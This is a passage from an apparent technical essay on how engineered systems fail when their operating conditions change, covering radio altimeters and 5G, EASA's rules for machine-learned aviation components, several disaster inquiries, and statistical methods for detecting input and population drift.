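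A change in Canada has since shown that an "unsafe condition" can depend entirely on an aircraft's surroundings. Canada had restricted masts near major airports, so the FAA had not needed to impose its limits on American aircraft flying there. In late March 2026 the Canadian regulator told the FAA that these exclusion zones would end on 1 July, and the FAA issued a directive that took effect on that date. An American aircraft with an old altimeter could land automatically in Canada on 30 June but not on 1 July, although the aircraft had not changed. The FAA estimated that the directive might affect about 1,000 American aircraft, but it had no firm data on how many had been modified since 2023.

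### New altimeters by 2030

The filters and replacements of 2023 will not be enough for long. In July 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction more of the spectrum next to the altimeters' band. From 31 December 2030, new networks may use frequencies up to 4.14 gigahertz, which shrinks the gap between the networks and the altimeters' band from 0.22 to 0.06 gigahertz. No altimeter in service can tolerate so small a gap, so the FAA signed a rule in July 2026 requiring new or upgraded equipment. Airliners must comply by 30 December 2030, the day before transmissions may start, and other aircraft that carry radio altimeters must comply by 31 October 2034.

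The rule states how much interference an altimeter must tolerate at each frequency. The FAA added a margin of six decibels, or about four times the expected power, partly to cover unforeseen factors. It also assumed that an aircraft might pass within 35 feet of a mast. CTIA wanted to assume a horizontal distance of 300 feet, based on the FAA's advice about obstacles near airports. A signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance, so it is about 73 times as strong at 35 feet as at 300 feet. Lockheed Martin argued for a shorter distance because drones can fly within 10 feet of a mast. The FAA kept 35 feet because it wanted altimeters to work in emergencies as well as on normal approaches.

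This time, the phone industry will cover most of the cost. The FAA estimates the total at $4.8–7.1 billion, of which the auction's winners will pay $3.8–5.6 billion through rebates to American operators. Foreign operators get no rebate and will have to pay the remaining $1.0–1.5 billion.

Airlines and manufacturers asked for a solution that they would only have to install once. The rule partly meets this request by requiring altimeters to tolerate interference at frequencies up to 5.6 gigahertz, far above any in the planned auction. But the FAA would not guarantee that the new altimeters will be compatible with future networks in the band just above theirs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also warned that operators who meet only the American limits might have to retrofit again if other regulators demand equipment built to the full industry standard. RTCA and its European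 counterpart, EUROCAE, expect to publish that standard in March 2027.

### Whether the altimeters were defective

The wireless industry's best argument is that altimeters had always picked up signals from outside their own band, and that phone masts merely exposed this weakness. A better filter would have blocked much of the signal from neighbouring bands, and the filters that airlines bought in 2023 show that this was technically possible. Spectrum regulators reassign frequencies fairly often, so a designer could have foreseen that a neighbouring band with weak signals might one day carry strong ones.

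The aviation industry could reply that the altimeters met every standard and had worked for decades beside satellite signals, and that others then deliberately changed the environment for profit while aircraft still relied on it. Better altimeters alone would also not have guaranteed safety, because transmitters leak some power into the altimeters' own band, and no filter can remove this interference without also removing the echo from the ground. For the frequencies already in use, the FCC's 2026 rules cut the permitted leakage into that band by 33 decibels, to about a two-thousandth of the old limit.

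A runtime monitor might have met the demand that a design at least report a failed assumption, but comparing altimeters would not have been a reliable way to do it. Most airliners carry two or three radio altimeters and compare their readings, but all of them receive the same frequencies in the same place, so one mast could disturb them together. An altimeter that detected interference and withdrew its reading would be safer than one that displayed a false height, but the aircraft would still lose its automatic landing, perhaps in the weather where the crew needed it most. Tolerating the interference is therefore the better remedy here, though designers could build in tolerance only once somebody had told them how much they needed.

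It seems unfair to call an altimeter from 1995 defective. One sold in 2022 is harder to judge. By then the FCC had published the new frequencies and power limits, and an RTCA study had shown how they might affect altimeters, but the manufacturer had no agreed figure for how much interference an altimeter should tolerate. The complete standard is still unfinished six years after the study.

Most of the blame probably belongs to the way the government divided responsibility between two agencies. The FAA points out that it may regulate aircraft and their operation but not the radio environment, while the FCC controls transmitters but does not certify aircraft. Each agency could do its own work properly and the combination of aircraft and transmitters could still be unsafe. The 2026 rules tacitly correct this, since the agencies coordinated their limits and dates before the auction. The rules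 also show that a government can make those who benefit from a change pay for adapting to it without deciding whether the old equipment was defective.

The absence of a known disaster does not show whether the altimeters need replacing. One member of the public told the FAA that replacement might be unnecessary because no systemic interference had occurred. But during that time, phone companies restricted their signals and pilots avoided certain landings, and these restrictions could equally explain the lack of interference.

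### EASA's scheme for machine-learned parts

The conditions of approval are harder to specify when a system includes a machine-learned part. EASA's main guidance is a concept paper. Its second issue (March 2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA describes the paper as a set of usable objectives but not yet definitive guidance. The paper calls for two descriptions of the operating conditions.

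The first is the operational domain, which covers the whole system. For a camera system that finds the runway, this might be daylight approaches to paved runways in visibility of at least five kilometres. The second is the ODD of the AI constituent, meaning the part that contains the trained model. It states the same limits in terms the model can use, such as the brightness and sharpness of the image and the size of the runway within it, and may add others. (In the car industry, "ODD" usually means the conditions for the whole vehicle.)

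Two descriptions help because a change may appear in only one of them. Suppose that airports replace incandescent runway lights with LEDs. The operational domain still includes "a lit runway at night", but the sensor may receive a very different image. Infrared vision systems on real aircraft have had this problem, because LEDs give off little of the heat that the sensors detect. A developer who had written down the expected strength of the lights in the image could check the new lights against that value.

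These descriptions are still difficult to write. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining them, noting that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do so.

EASA then wants the system to monitor the range and distribution of its inputs during operation, and to tell users when the inputs leave the limits within which the developers can vouch for the model. A range check can catch a single image that is too dark, but detecting a shift towards difficult images requires comparing many of them, because each may be acceptable on its own. Researchers have tested such monitors on vision-based landing systems, with mixed success.

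Continuous safety assessment extends the checking to the whole fleet. Before approval, the developer decides which data to record and chooses the measurements, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. For the runway finder, the developer might count how often pilots reject the system's estimate, and investigate if the rate over three months is double the rate in testing. These measurements and thresholds closely resemble the safety performance indicators of UL 4600. They also add a planned search for change that can begin before a dangerous failure, which ordinary continuing airworthiness lacks.

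### Why EASA excludes learning in service

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would turn much of this approach into formal specifications. The EU's AI Act leaves aviation largely to its own regulators, so the proposal would also apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aircraft. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add other techniques later, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace.

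The proposal does not allow a certified system to keep learning while it operates. In Halldale's article on the proposal, *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it wants innovation to develop within "clearly defined and manageable safety boundaries". Developers may retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a controlled and documented change. Until then, in-service monitoring must detect any decline in performance.

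This caution is reasonable because models that kept learning would move away from the behaviour that testers examined and would also diverge from one another. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own flights, the airline would soon have 500 slightly different models, and an error found in one might not exist in the others. The regulator could no longer confidently issue a directive for "the same type design". A model might also learn unsafe behaviour from successful flights, much like the operators Denney and Pai describe, who relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong.

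Freezing a model slows the response to drift. A frozen model cannot adjust to new runway lights, however many it encounters, until the developer has collected images, retrained it, tested it and had the change accepted. Operators may have to restrict the system for months, as airlines did with their altimeters. The delay is reasonable where pilots can land without the system. It will be harder to accept for an aircraft with no pilot, which might have no other way to find the runway.

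The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that a system may stop answering at the limits of its domain, or invent an answer without warning the crew. The association wants periodic reassessment as well as continuous monitoring. Periodic reassessments would bring aviation closer to the ten-year reviews of nuclear plants, and would be a reason to re-examine assumptions that the monitoring does not measure.

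### Unfinished rules

NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and EASA needs a second proposal to connect it to the existing regulations for aircraft, crews, air traffic control and airports. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. It was not on EASA's list of proposals at the end of May, and a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September described the first proposal without mentioning a second. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards requirements for each domain that month.

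In June EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations that may have no human user. For such operations, telling the user that an input is out of range will no longer be enough. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

Engineers also lack a finished counterpart to DO-178C for trained models. EUROCAE and SAE are writing one as ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

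The first approvals may come before all of this is in place. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun warnings as the most likely first application, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. EASA can set conditions for an individual project before general rules exist, so the makers of these early systems may have to negotiate their monitoring duties case by case. If a maker later misses a change, an investigator will have to look at what it agreed with EASA, because there will be no common standard for comparison.

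## Could the change have been foreseen?

Official inquiries have established in detail who knew what before the failures of a rocket, a nuclear plant and a bridge. For a fleet of robotaxis, the evidence comes mostly from the company that runs it.

### Ariane 5 and the untested trajectory

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the loss to guidance software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value had always stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number overflowed and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit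 ran the same software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier.

The engineers knew about this type of error. They had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, but the engineers did not record their reasoning in the source code, where a later reviewer might have questioned it.

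The project knew about the change in advance, because it had planned the new trajectory itself. But the partners agreed to leave the trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated signals was feasible and would have exposed the fault. The team had meant to include real guidance units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models, for reasons the inquiry board considered technically valid. The calculation that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Arianes it allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late halt, and launch staff had used it once, in 1989.

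The board attributed the loss to errors of specification and design. It recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the software about its input values, much the same remedy as Leveson's list of assumptions. In the 5G dispute, one agency changed the conditions on which another agency's industry relied, whereas a single project controlled both the rocket's path and its software, so there is much less excuse for not foreseeing the change.

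### Fukushima and the 15-metre estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* explains that this was the height observed at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The designers had no records of large tsunamis at the site and took this as support for the figure. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami of around 15 metres into the plant. The flooding disabled the power supplies that the cooling systems needed, and fuel melted in three reactors.

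Strictly speaking, the sea had not changed. An earthquake of that size was as possible when the plant opened as it was in 2011, and what changed was the evidence. A timeline from Nuclear Engineering International and the IAEA's account show how TEPCO's estimates rose:

| When | Estimated tsunami height | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 3.1 metres | Built the plant to this level |
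| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 metres | Raised pumps, made buildings more watertight and drafted new procedures |
| 2007–2009 | About 15 metres, in a trial calculation | Asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method |
| 2009 | 6.1 metres, using the accepted method | Raised the motors of the pumps that remove heat |

The accepted method relied on historical data and assumed that no tsunami would start directly offshore from the plant. The trial calculation instead used a government earthquake research body's 2002 model, which allowed for a large earthquake there even though there was no historical example. The review was still in progress when the tsunami struck. TEPCO had taken no interim precautions against the higher estimate, and the regulator had not demanded any.

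TEPCO had some grounds for its position. It describes the trial calculation as part of an internal investigation and points out that Fukushima Prefecture's tsunami estimates in 2007 and 2008 did not exceed the company's own. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake credible off that coast, although earthquakes of about that size had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964.

Japanese institutions have reached opposite conclusions from this record. The parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, called the accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". In 2022 the Tokyo District Court also found the tsunami foreseeable and ordered former executives to pay 13 trillion yen in a shareholder suit, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).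 In March 2025, Newsday reported, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two executives on criminal charges. The court held that nobody could have predicted such a tsunami from the 2002 projection, which experts had not regarded as reliable.

A forecast can justify a precaution even if it is too uncertain to support a criminal conviction. Suppose that TEPCO's engineers had given the 2002 model a 10% chance of being right, and that the model, if right, implied a tsunami large enough to cause a meltdown once in 500 years. The yearly chance of a meltdown from this cause would be 0.1 × 1/500, or 1 in 5,000. A common international target for older reactors is less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation, so the risk from tsunamis alone would have been twice the limit.

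Some precautions did not depend on the model. The IAEA mentions that TEPCO took no measures to keep the emergency diesel generators from flooding. In 1999 a storm surge had flooded part of a French nuclear plant, and in 2007 an earthquake broke a pipe, which flooded a reactor building at another TEPCO plant. These events were reason enough to ask what would happen if water reached the generators, wherever it came from. Japan did not require operators to reassess such hazards during a plant's life, as a periodic safety review would have required.

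### The Baltimore bridge and its growing ships

The Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in 1977, when the largest container ships were about 210 metres long. In March 2024 the *Dali*, a 300-metre ship, lost power and steering and hit one of the bridge's piers with over four times the force that the pier could withstand. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the loss of power to a badly placed label that had kept a wire from seating properly. It also blamed the lack of measures to make the bridge less vulnerable to ships.

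The bridge code the designers followed did not mention ship strikes, but they still gave the main piers fenders and placed four "dolphins", concrete-filled steel cylinders, in the water nearby. In 1980, a ship with about a tenth of the *Dali*'s displacement lost its steering and hit the same pier. The fender stopped the ship with only minor damage to the pier, and the owner rebuilt the fender to its original design.

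Another ship brought down the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida that year, and 35 people died. This eventually led AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, to publish a method in 1991 for calculating a bridge's risk. In outline, for each pier and type of ship:

yearly chance of collapse = ships per year × chance that a ship goes off course × chance that it then hits the pier × chance that the pier then fails × a factor for the pier's protection

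Busier traffic raises the first term and heavier ships raise the fourth, so the result can increase even if the bridge doesn't change. AASHTO recommended the calculation for existing bridges, but neither AASHTO nor the federal highway agency could require owners to do it. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, never did the calculation.

After the collapse, the NTSB did the calculation itself and put the annual risk of collapse at 0.0029, or about 1 in 340. That is almost 30 times AASHTO's limit for an important bridge, which is 1 in 10,000. Replacing the bridge will cost at least $4.3 billion, so the expected loss was about $12.6 million a year, not counting deaths. The Delaware Memorial Bridge, also exposed to large ships, was getting eight much bigger dolphins for $90–100 million. Costs differ from bridge to bridge, but if similar protection had removed the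 whole risk in Baltimore, it would have paid for itself in about eight years.

Baltimore's harbour safety committee had also discussed the problem. At a meeting in March 2006, the owner's representative said that the Key Bridge had not been designed to withstand a collision with a large ship. The subject stayed in the minutes for years, but no action followed. In 2016 the expanded Panama Canal opened to bigger ships, which was a clear "signpost", in Leveson's sense, that a new analysis was needed. In 2021 and 2023, inspectors rated the bridge's pier protection as in place and functioning properly. They were right about its condition, but their job did not include assessing whether it was still strong enough for the ships passing the bridge.

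The NTSB's finding fits the upkeep view better than the demanding view of design. The NTSB criticised the bridge's owner for not doing a calculation that had been available for more than 30 years, but did not criticise the engineers of the 1970s for failing to foresee a ship like the *Dali*.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo suspended its service in the area until the next day.

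Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the San Francisco outage, the company said it was adapting them to its "current scale". By then its fleet had grown to more than 2,500 vehicles across several cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

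Growth can break such a system without warning. Suppose a robotaxi asks for help once an hour on a normal day, but once every ten minutes of driving during a power cut. Ten staff take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. With 100 cars, they receive about 100 requests an hour on a normal day and at most 600 in a power cut, so they can handle both. If the fleet grows to 800 cars, they can still handle a normal day. But in a long power cut, the queue would grow until each car waited about 30 minutes for every ten minutes it drove, leaving about 600 of the 800 cars standing still at any moment. Neither years of normal days nor a power cut when the fleet had 100 cars would have revealed this problem.

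Outsiders had foreseen the general problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith called the road conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and a colleague had earlier urged developers and regulators to plan for emergencies that overwhelm remote staff, and a federal advisory committee had recommended similar planning in late 2024. Waymo controlled the size of its fleet, so it could have repeated the calculation each time it added cars. Its account omits the number of requests the cars made and the number of people on duty, so it is hard to tell how far short the system fell.

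### How foreseeable the four changes were

"Ordinary effort" here means a test, calculation or drill that a competent team could have carried out with the methods and data of the time.

| Case | Design assumption | What changed | Who knew beforehand | Was it foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The horizontal-speed value fits in 16 bits | The rocket's trajectory | The project's partners | The change was foreseen, and its effect was foreseeable with ordinary effort |
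| Fukushima Daiichi | No tsunami exceeds 3.1 metres | The evidence about earthquakes offshore | TEPCO and the regulator | A tsunami above 3.1 metres was foreseen. One of 15 metres was calculated but disputed. The magnitude 9 earthquake was neither foreseen nor foreseeable with ordinary effort |
| Key Bridge | The original pier protection is enough | The size and number of ships | The owner, pilots and port officials | The change was foreseen, and the risk was foreseeable with ordinary effort |
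| Waymo | Staff can answer requests promptly | The size of the fleet, then a large power cut | Outside experts, in general terms | Foreseeable with ordinary effort |

Fukushima's row has three answers because foreseeability depends on how precisely one describes the event. A court that asks whether a magnitude 9 earthquake was foreseeable will be more lenient than an engineer who asks whether water in the generator room was foreseeable.

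### What inquiries leave out

These cases do not show that engineers can usually foresee change. Inquiries study disasters, and nobody searches the files for warnings about things that never happened. A large organisation that has suffered a disaster will nearly always have a memo, a meeting or a calculation that pointed towards it.

Suppose a system rests on 1,000 assumptions, and people have expressed doubts about 100 of them. Five assumptions eventually fail, four of which had been doubted. Inquiries into the failures would find an ignored warning in four cases out of five. Yet a manager who had acted on all 100 warnings would have prevented only four failures. The manager may still have been wrong to ignore them, especially if the checks were cheap, but the inquiries alone would make the choice look far easier than it was. Hindsight bias, which misled the students in the drawbridge experiment,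 would make it look easier still.

The inquiries give some evidence of the missing cases. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that the project's reviews had successfully handled "literally thousands of problems". At Fukushima, the shaking went well beyond what the designers had assumed, but generous margins against earthquakes protected the plant, and the IAEA found no sign that the shaking damaged the main safety features. Without the tsunami, few people outside the industry would have heard of that mistaken assumption.

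Explanations based on an organisation's culture are especially hard to test this way. The International House of Japan (2026) cites an American finding from 2014 that the lack of a strong safety culture contributed to the Fukushima accident. That may well be true, but TEPCO also ran the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, whose reactors shut down safely after the same earthquake and tsunami.

The bridge investigation offers the best remedy because the NTSB also looked at bridges that were still standing. It found 68 that predated the 1991 guidance, carried traffic over large ships and lacked an up-to-date assessment, and it asked their 30 owners to do the calculation. Of the 13 owners that had finished by the time of the final report, eight had only bridges below the limit and five had at least one above it. The Banner reported that a dozen bridges exceeded the limit, including another owned by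 the Maryland authority. So some old bridges pass the calculation, but enough fail that owners would face real costs if they acted on the results.

Most owners who ignored such an alarm would also avoid a collapse. A bridge with the Key Bridge's level of risk has about a 97% chance of surviving the next ten years. If it survived, its owner would appear to have saved money sensibly, and no inquiry would examine the minutes of the decision.

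### The heavy-tail argument

A defender of designers can go further and argue that rare situations are too numerous for even a diligent team to list in advance. Koopman and Widen describe this "heavy tail", and it matters how the danger is spread across kinds of situation.

Suppose a driverless car meets ten dangerous situations per million miles in each of two cities. The first city has only ten kinds of dangerous situation, each occurring once in a million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in ten billion miles. If engineers tested the car for 100 million miles in each city, roughly the distance that Waymo says its cars had driven autonomously by the end of 2025, they would meet every kind in the first city about 100 times and could remove the danger entirely. In the second, they would meet about 1,000 dangerous situations, almost all of them different, and fixing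 them all would remove about 1% of the danger.

To tell which city they are working in, a developer has to check how often the same kind of incident comes up twice, as the Good–Turing estimate does. The total number of incidents does not help, because it is the same in both cities.

Ship strikes provide some evidence of a tail. The NTSB examined American casualty records from 2002 to 2023 and found that most bridge strikes were unrelated to a loss of power, propulsion or steering. In separate investigations, it blamed a pilot impaired by prescription drugs, a crew's poor performance and a sudden storm. The *Dali* had thousands of terminal connections, and nobody could have been expected to predict which one would fail, or near which bridge.

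But all these causes led to the same event, a ship hitting a bridge, and a dolphin stops a ship whatever the cause. Such collisions were not rare, since large ships had struck 40 of the 176 bridges in the federal list, or 23%, during those 22 years. The NTSB therefore concluded that, given the "innumerable range of potential factors", the bridges themselves had to become less vulnerable.

The same approach would have helped in the other cases. The Ariane board recommended that guidance units keep sending their best estimate after an error instead of shutting down, which would limit the harm from many software faults that nobody had listed. Watertight generator rooms protect against a burst pipe as well as a tsunami. Waymo could plan for any event that makes most of its cars ask for help at once, such as a power cut or an earthquake. Koopman told reporters that regulators should demand proof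 that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

Designers can therefore reasonably cite the heavy tail when accused of failing to list a particular cause, but the defence is weak when many causes lead to a harm that they could have limited directly. It remains strong where no barrier is available to limit the harm. If a car does not recognise a construction worker in yellow clothing as a person, no physical barrier like a dolphin stands between them, and the accident is avoidable only if something detects the error in the second or two before the car arrives.

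## Can a system detect the change in time?

When no barrier can limit the harm, safety depends on noticing the problem early enough. A car that encounters an unfamiliar object has only a fraction of a second and a few camera frames to detect it. A hospital whose patient population is gradually changing has weeks, but each patient may look normal, so someone has to compare groups of patients. Engineers use different methods for these two tasks, which fail in different ways.

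### Flagging a single strange input

Most detectors for single inputs compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Dario and colleagues built a simple one for their runway finder:

1. Before release, engineers measure four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges.
2. They fit a curve to the measurements of each property and mark off the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%.
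3. In flight, the monitor measures the same properties of each new image.
4. If any of them falls outside its range, the monitor rejects the image before the model processes it.

Some ordinary images will fail this check. If each range leaves out 1% of the training images and the four properties vary independently, the check will reject about 4% of images like those in the training set (1 − 0.99⁴).

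Other detectors look inside the model. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. Engineers can record the average features of the training images and then measure how far a new image lies from that average. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new image's features, μ is the average, and Σ describes how the features usually vary together. With only one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Rejecting any answer with a model confidence below, say, 70% takes less computation, but neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

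Wherever engineers set the alarm threshold, they trade missed dangers against false alarms. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so even a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of them raises 108 false alarms an hour. If a car meets a truly dangerous input once in 100 hours, and the monitor always catches it, only about one alarm in 10,800 is genuine.

Designers can filter the alarms, for example by waiting for three flagged frames in a row. But errors come in clusters because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, which makes the filter less effective. Suppose 90% of wrongly flagged frames are followed by another. The 108 flagged frames then form about 11 runs an hour, 81% of which last at least three frames, so nearly nine false alarms an hour remain. If the errors were independent, there would be about one every 9,000 hours. The filter delays a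 genuine alarm by only two frames, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about two metres.

### Testing whether a population has changed

To find out whether a population has changed, statisticians use a two-sample test. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied one to chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. It works as follows:

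1. Take a reference sample, such as 500 X-rays from one month, and a new sample of 500 from a later month.
2. Reduce each image to a short list of numbers. Kore and colleagues used a network that compresses an image into 512 numbers, the diagnostic model's own 14 outputs, or both.
3. Measure how much the two groups differ.
4. Mix all the images together, deal them at random into two new groups and measure the difference again. Repeat this many times.
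5. Count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. If this is rare, the population has probably changed.

For the third step they used the maximum mean discrepancy, which relies on a measure of how similar two images are:

discrepancy² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

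If both samples come from the same population, images are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. If b of 999 random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000. For example, if b is 19, the p-value is 0.02, below the usual limit of 0.05.

The test is easy to run because it doesn't require diagnoses. But a hospital that runs it every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes (52 × 0.05 = 2.6).

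The test also needs a lot of images. Kore and colleagues replaced a growing part of the new sample with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected the change once the added men made up 40% of the new sample, but with 500 images it never did. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The test was also more sensitive to changes in some age groups than in others. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered it, but it took 30% for patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, so a hospital cannot assume its monitor protects all patients equally.

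Factories have long used a simpler method, statistical process control, in which staff plot a measurement every day and investigate when it leaves its usual range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applied this to medical images, assuming 100 images a day for 60 days. The method detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays, and from one public dataset to another. Both changes are much larger than a gradual shift in a hospital's patients.

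### Changes that a detector cannot find

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an algorithm can learn to detect every kind of strange input when its training data contain only normal ones. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that in general it cannot. If some strange inputs look exactly like normal ones, no rule can separate them, but learning can be impossible even when the two never overlap. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, although detection is possible under some conditions, such as when strange images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style.

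*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a lack of overlap between normal and strange inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm can collect any amount of data. Detection becomes possible if a definite gap separates the two.

Suppose a sensor has recorded normal values of 40 and 42 and now reads 41. Those records are consistent with 41 being either a new normal value or a sign of danger. If engineers know that every dangerous value is at least five units from every normal one, 41 must be normal. If they also know how wide the normal range can be, they can work out in advance how many recordings the detector needs. Without a known limit on that range, the detector can still learn, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

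These theorems are about detecting every possible shift, and do not prevent an engineer from building a good fog detector. A system could therefore meet a duty to detect a specific condition, such as visibility below 60 metres, but not a duty to detect "any change".

Concept shift sets another limit on detection. In pure concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. A monitor without outcome data has only the inputs and the model's outputs, which the model computes from the inputs, so the distribution of the monitor's data also stays the same. It will therefore raise alarms exactly as often as if nothing had changed.

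Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom are ill. Doctors then adopt a narrower definition of the disease, under which only 30 of the same 100 count as ill. The charts and flags are the same, but half of the correct alerts are now false. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that methods for estimating accuracy without outcomes can fail when errors change but the monitored signal does not.

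Real changes are seldom so pure. A new definition may come with new tests that alter the inputs, but a designer cannot count on that. Label shift is easier to detect but easy to misread. In the earlier example of a diagnostic test, a two-sample test would detect the drop in alerts, but it would not show that the remaining alerts had become less likely to be correct.

### How many confirmed cases a hospital needs

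A hospital that does learn the outcomes can measure accuracy directly, but it needs enough patients who really have the disease. The approximate number of cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁ is:

cases = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

The figure 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the result is (0.494 + 0.337)² / 0.1², or about 69 cases. If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to follow up about 6,900 patients. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 250 cases, or 25,000 patients.

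Sepsis is more common than that. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found it in 2.2% to 7.1% of hospital visits at four American health systems. One of them, MetroHealth in Cleveland, recorded 1,850 cases in just over a year. At that rate it would record 69 in about two weeks, while a hospital with 20 cases a year would need about three and a half years.

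Recorded outcomes are not always reliable. That study counted patients as cases only if they had signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, defined as staff having ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient whom both the model and the staff missed would not be counted, which makes the model's sensitivity look better than it is. An alert could also prompt staff to place those orders, making the alert appear correct.

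Measured performance also depends on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same updated Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. Its positive predictive value was 14.5% with one score per patient and 4% with every prediction counted separately. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second could report a large drop in performance even though the model had not changed.

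### Strange inputs and wrong answers

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs is useful for safety only if those are the inputs that the model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how closely these two groups of inputs match. They used networks that other researchers had trained on three standard collections of small images, and combined each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some showed new kinds of object, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and some were altered to fool the network. With two types of network, this gave 54 scenarios.

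Researchers simulated a perfect detector of strange images by telling it which images were strange. When the strange images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of an image classifier's errors in over half of the scenarios, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector missed more errors when the images were altered, and it also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

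The experiment also showed that the line between normal and "strange" images can be arbitrary. As the researchers brightened the images step by step, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no clear step at which the images stopped being normal. The ranking of six real monitors depended on whether the researchers scored them on finding strange images or on finding errors, so a maker who relied on the usual benchmark could choose the wrong monitor.

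Dario and colleagues ran a test closer to a real application, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. Their model was wrong on about 20% of the images, partly because they counted an answer as correct only if it closely matched the runway's true outline. They tried three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, another used the four image properties described above, and the third looked for unusual features inside the model. The last column below is a calculation for comparison, and all figures are per 1,000 images:

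| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good answers rejected | Errors that rejecting as many images at random would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
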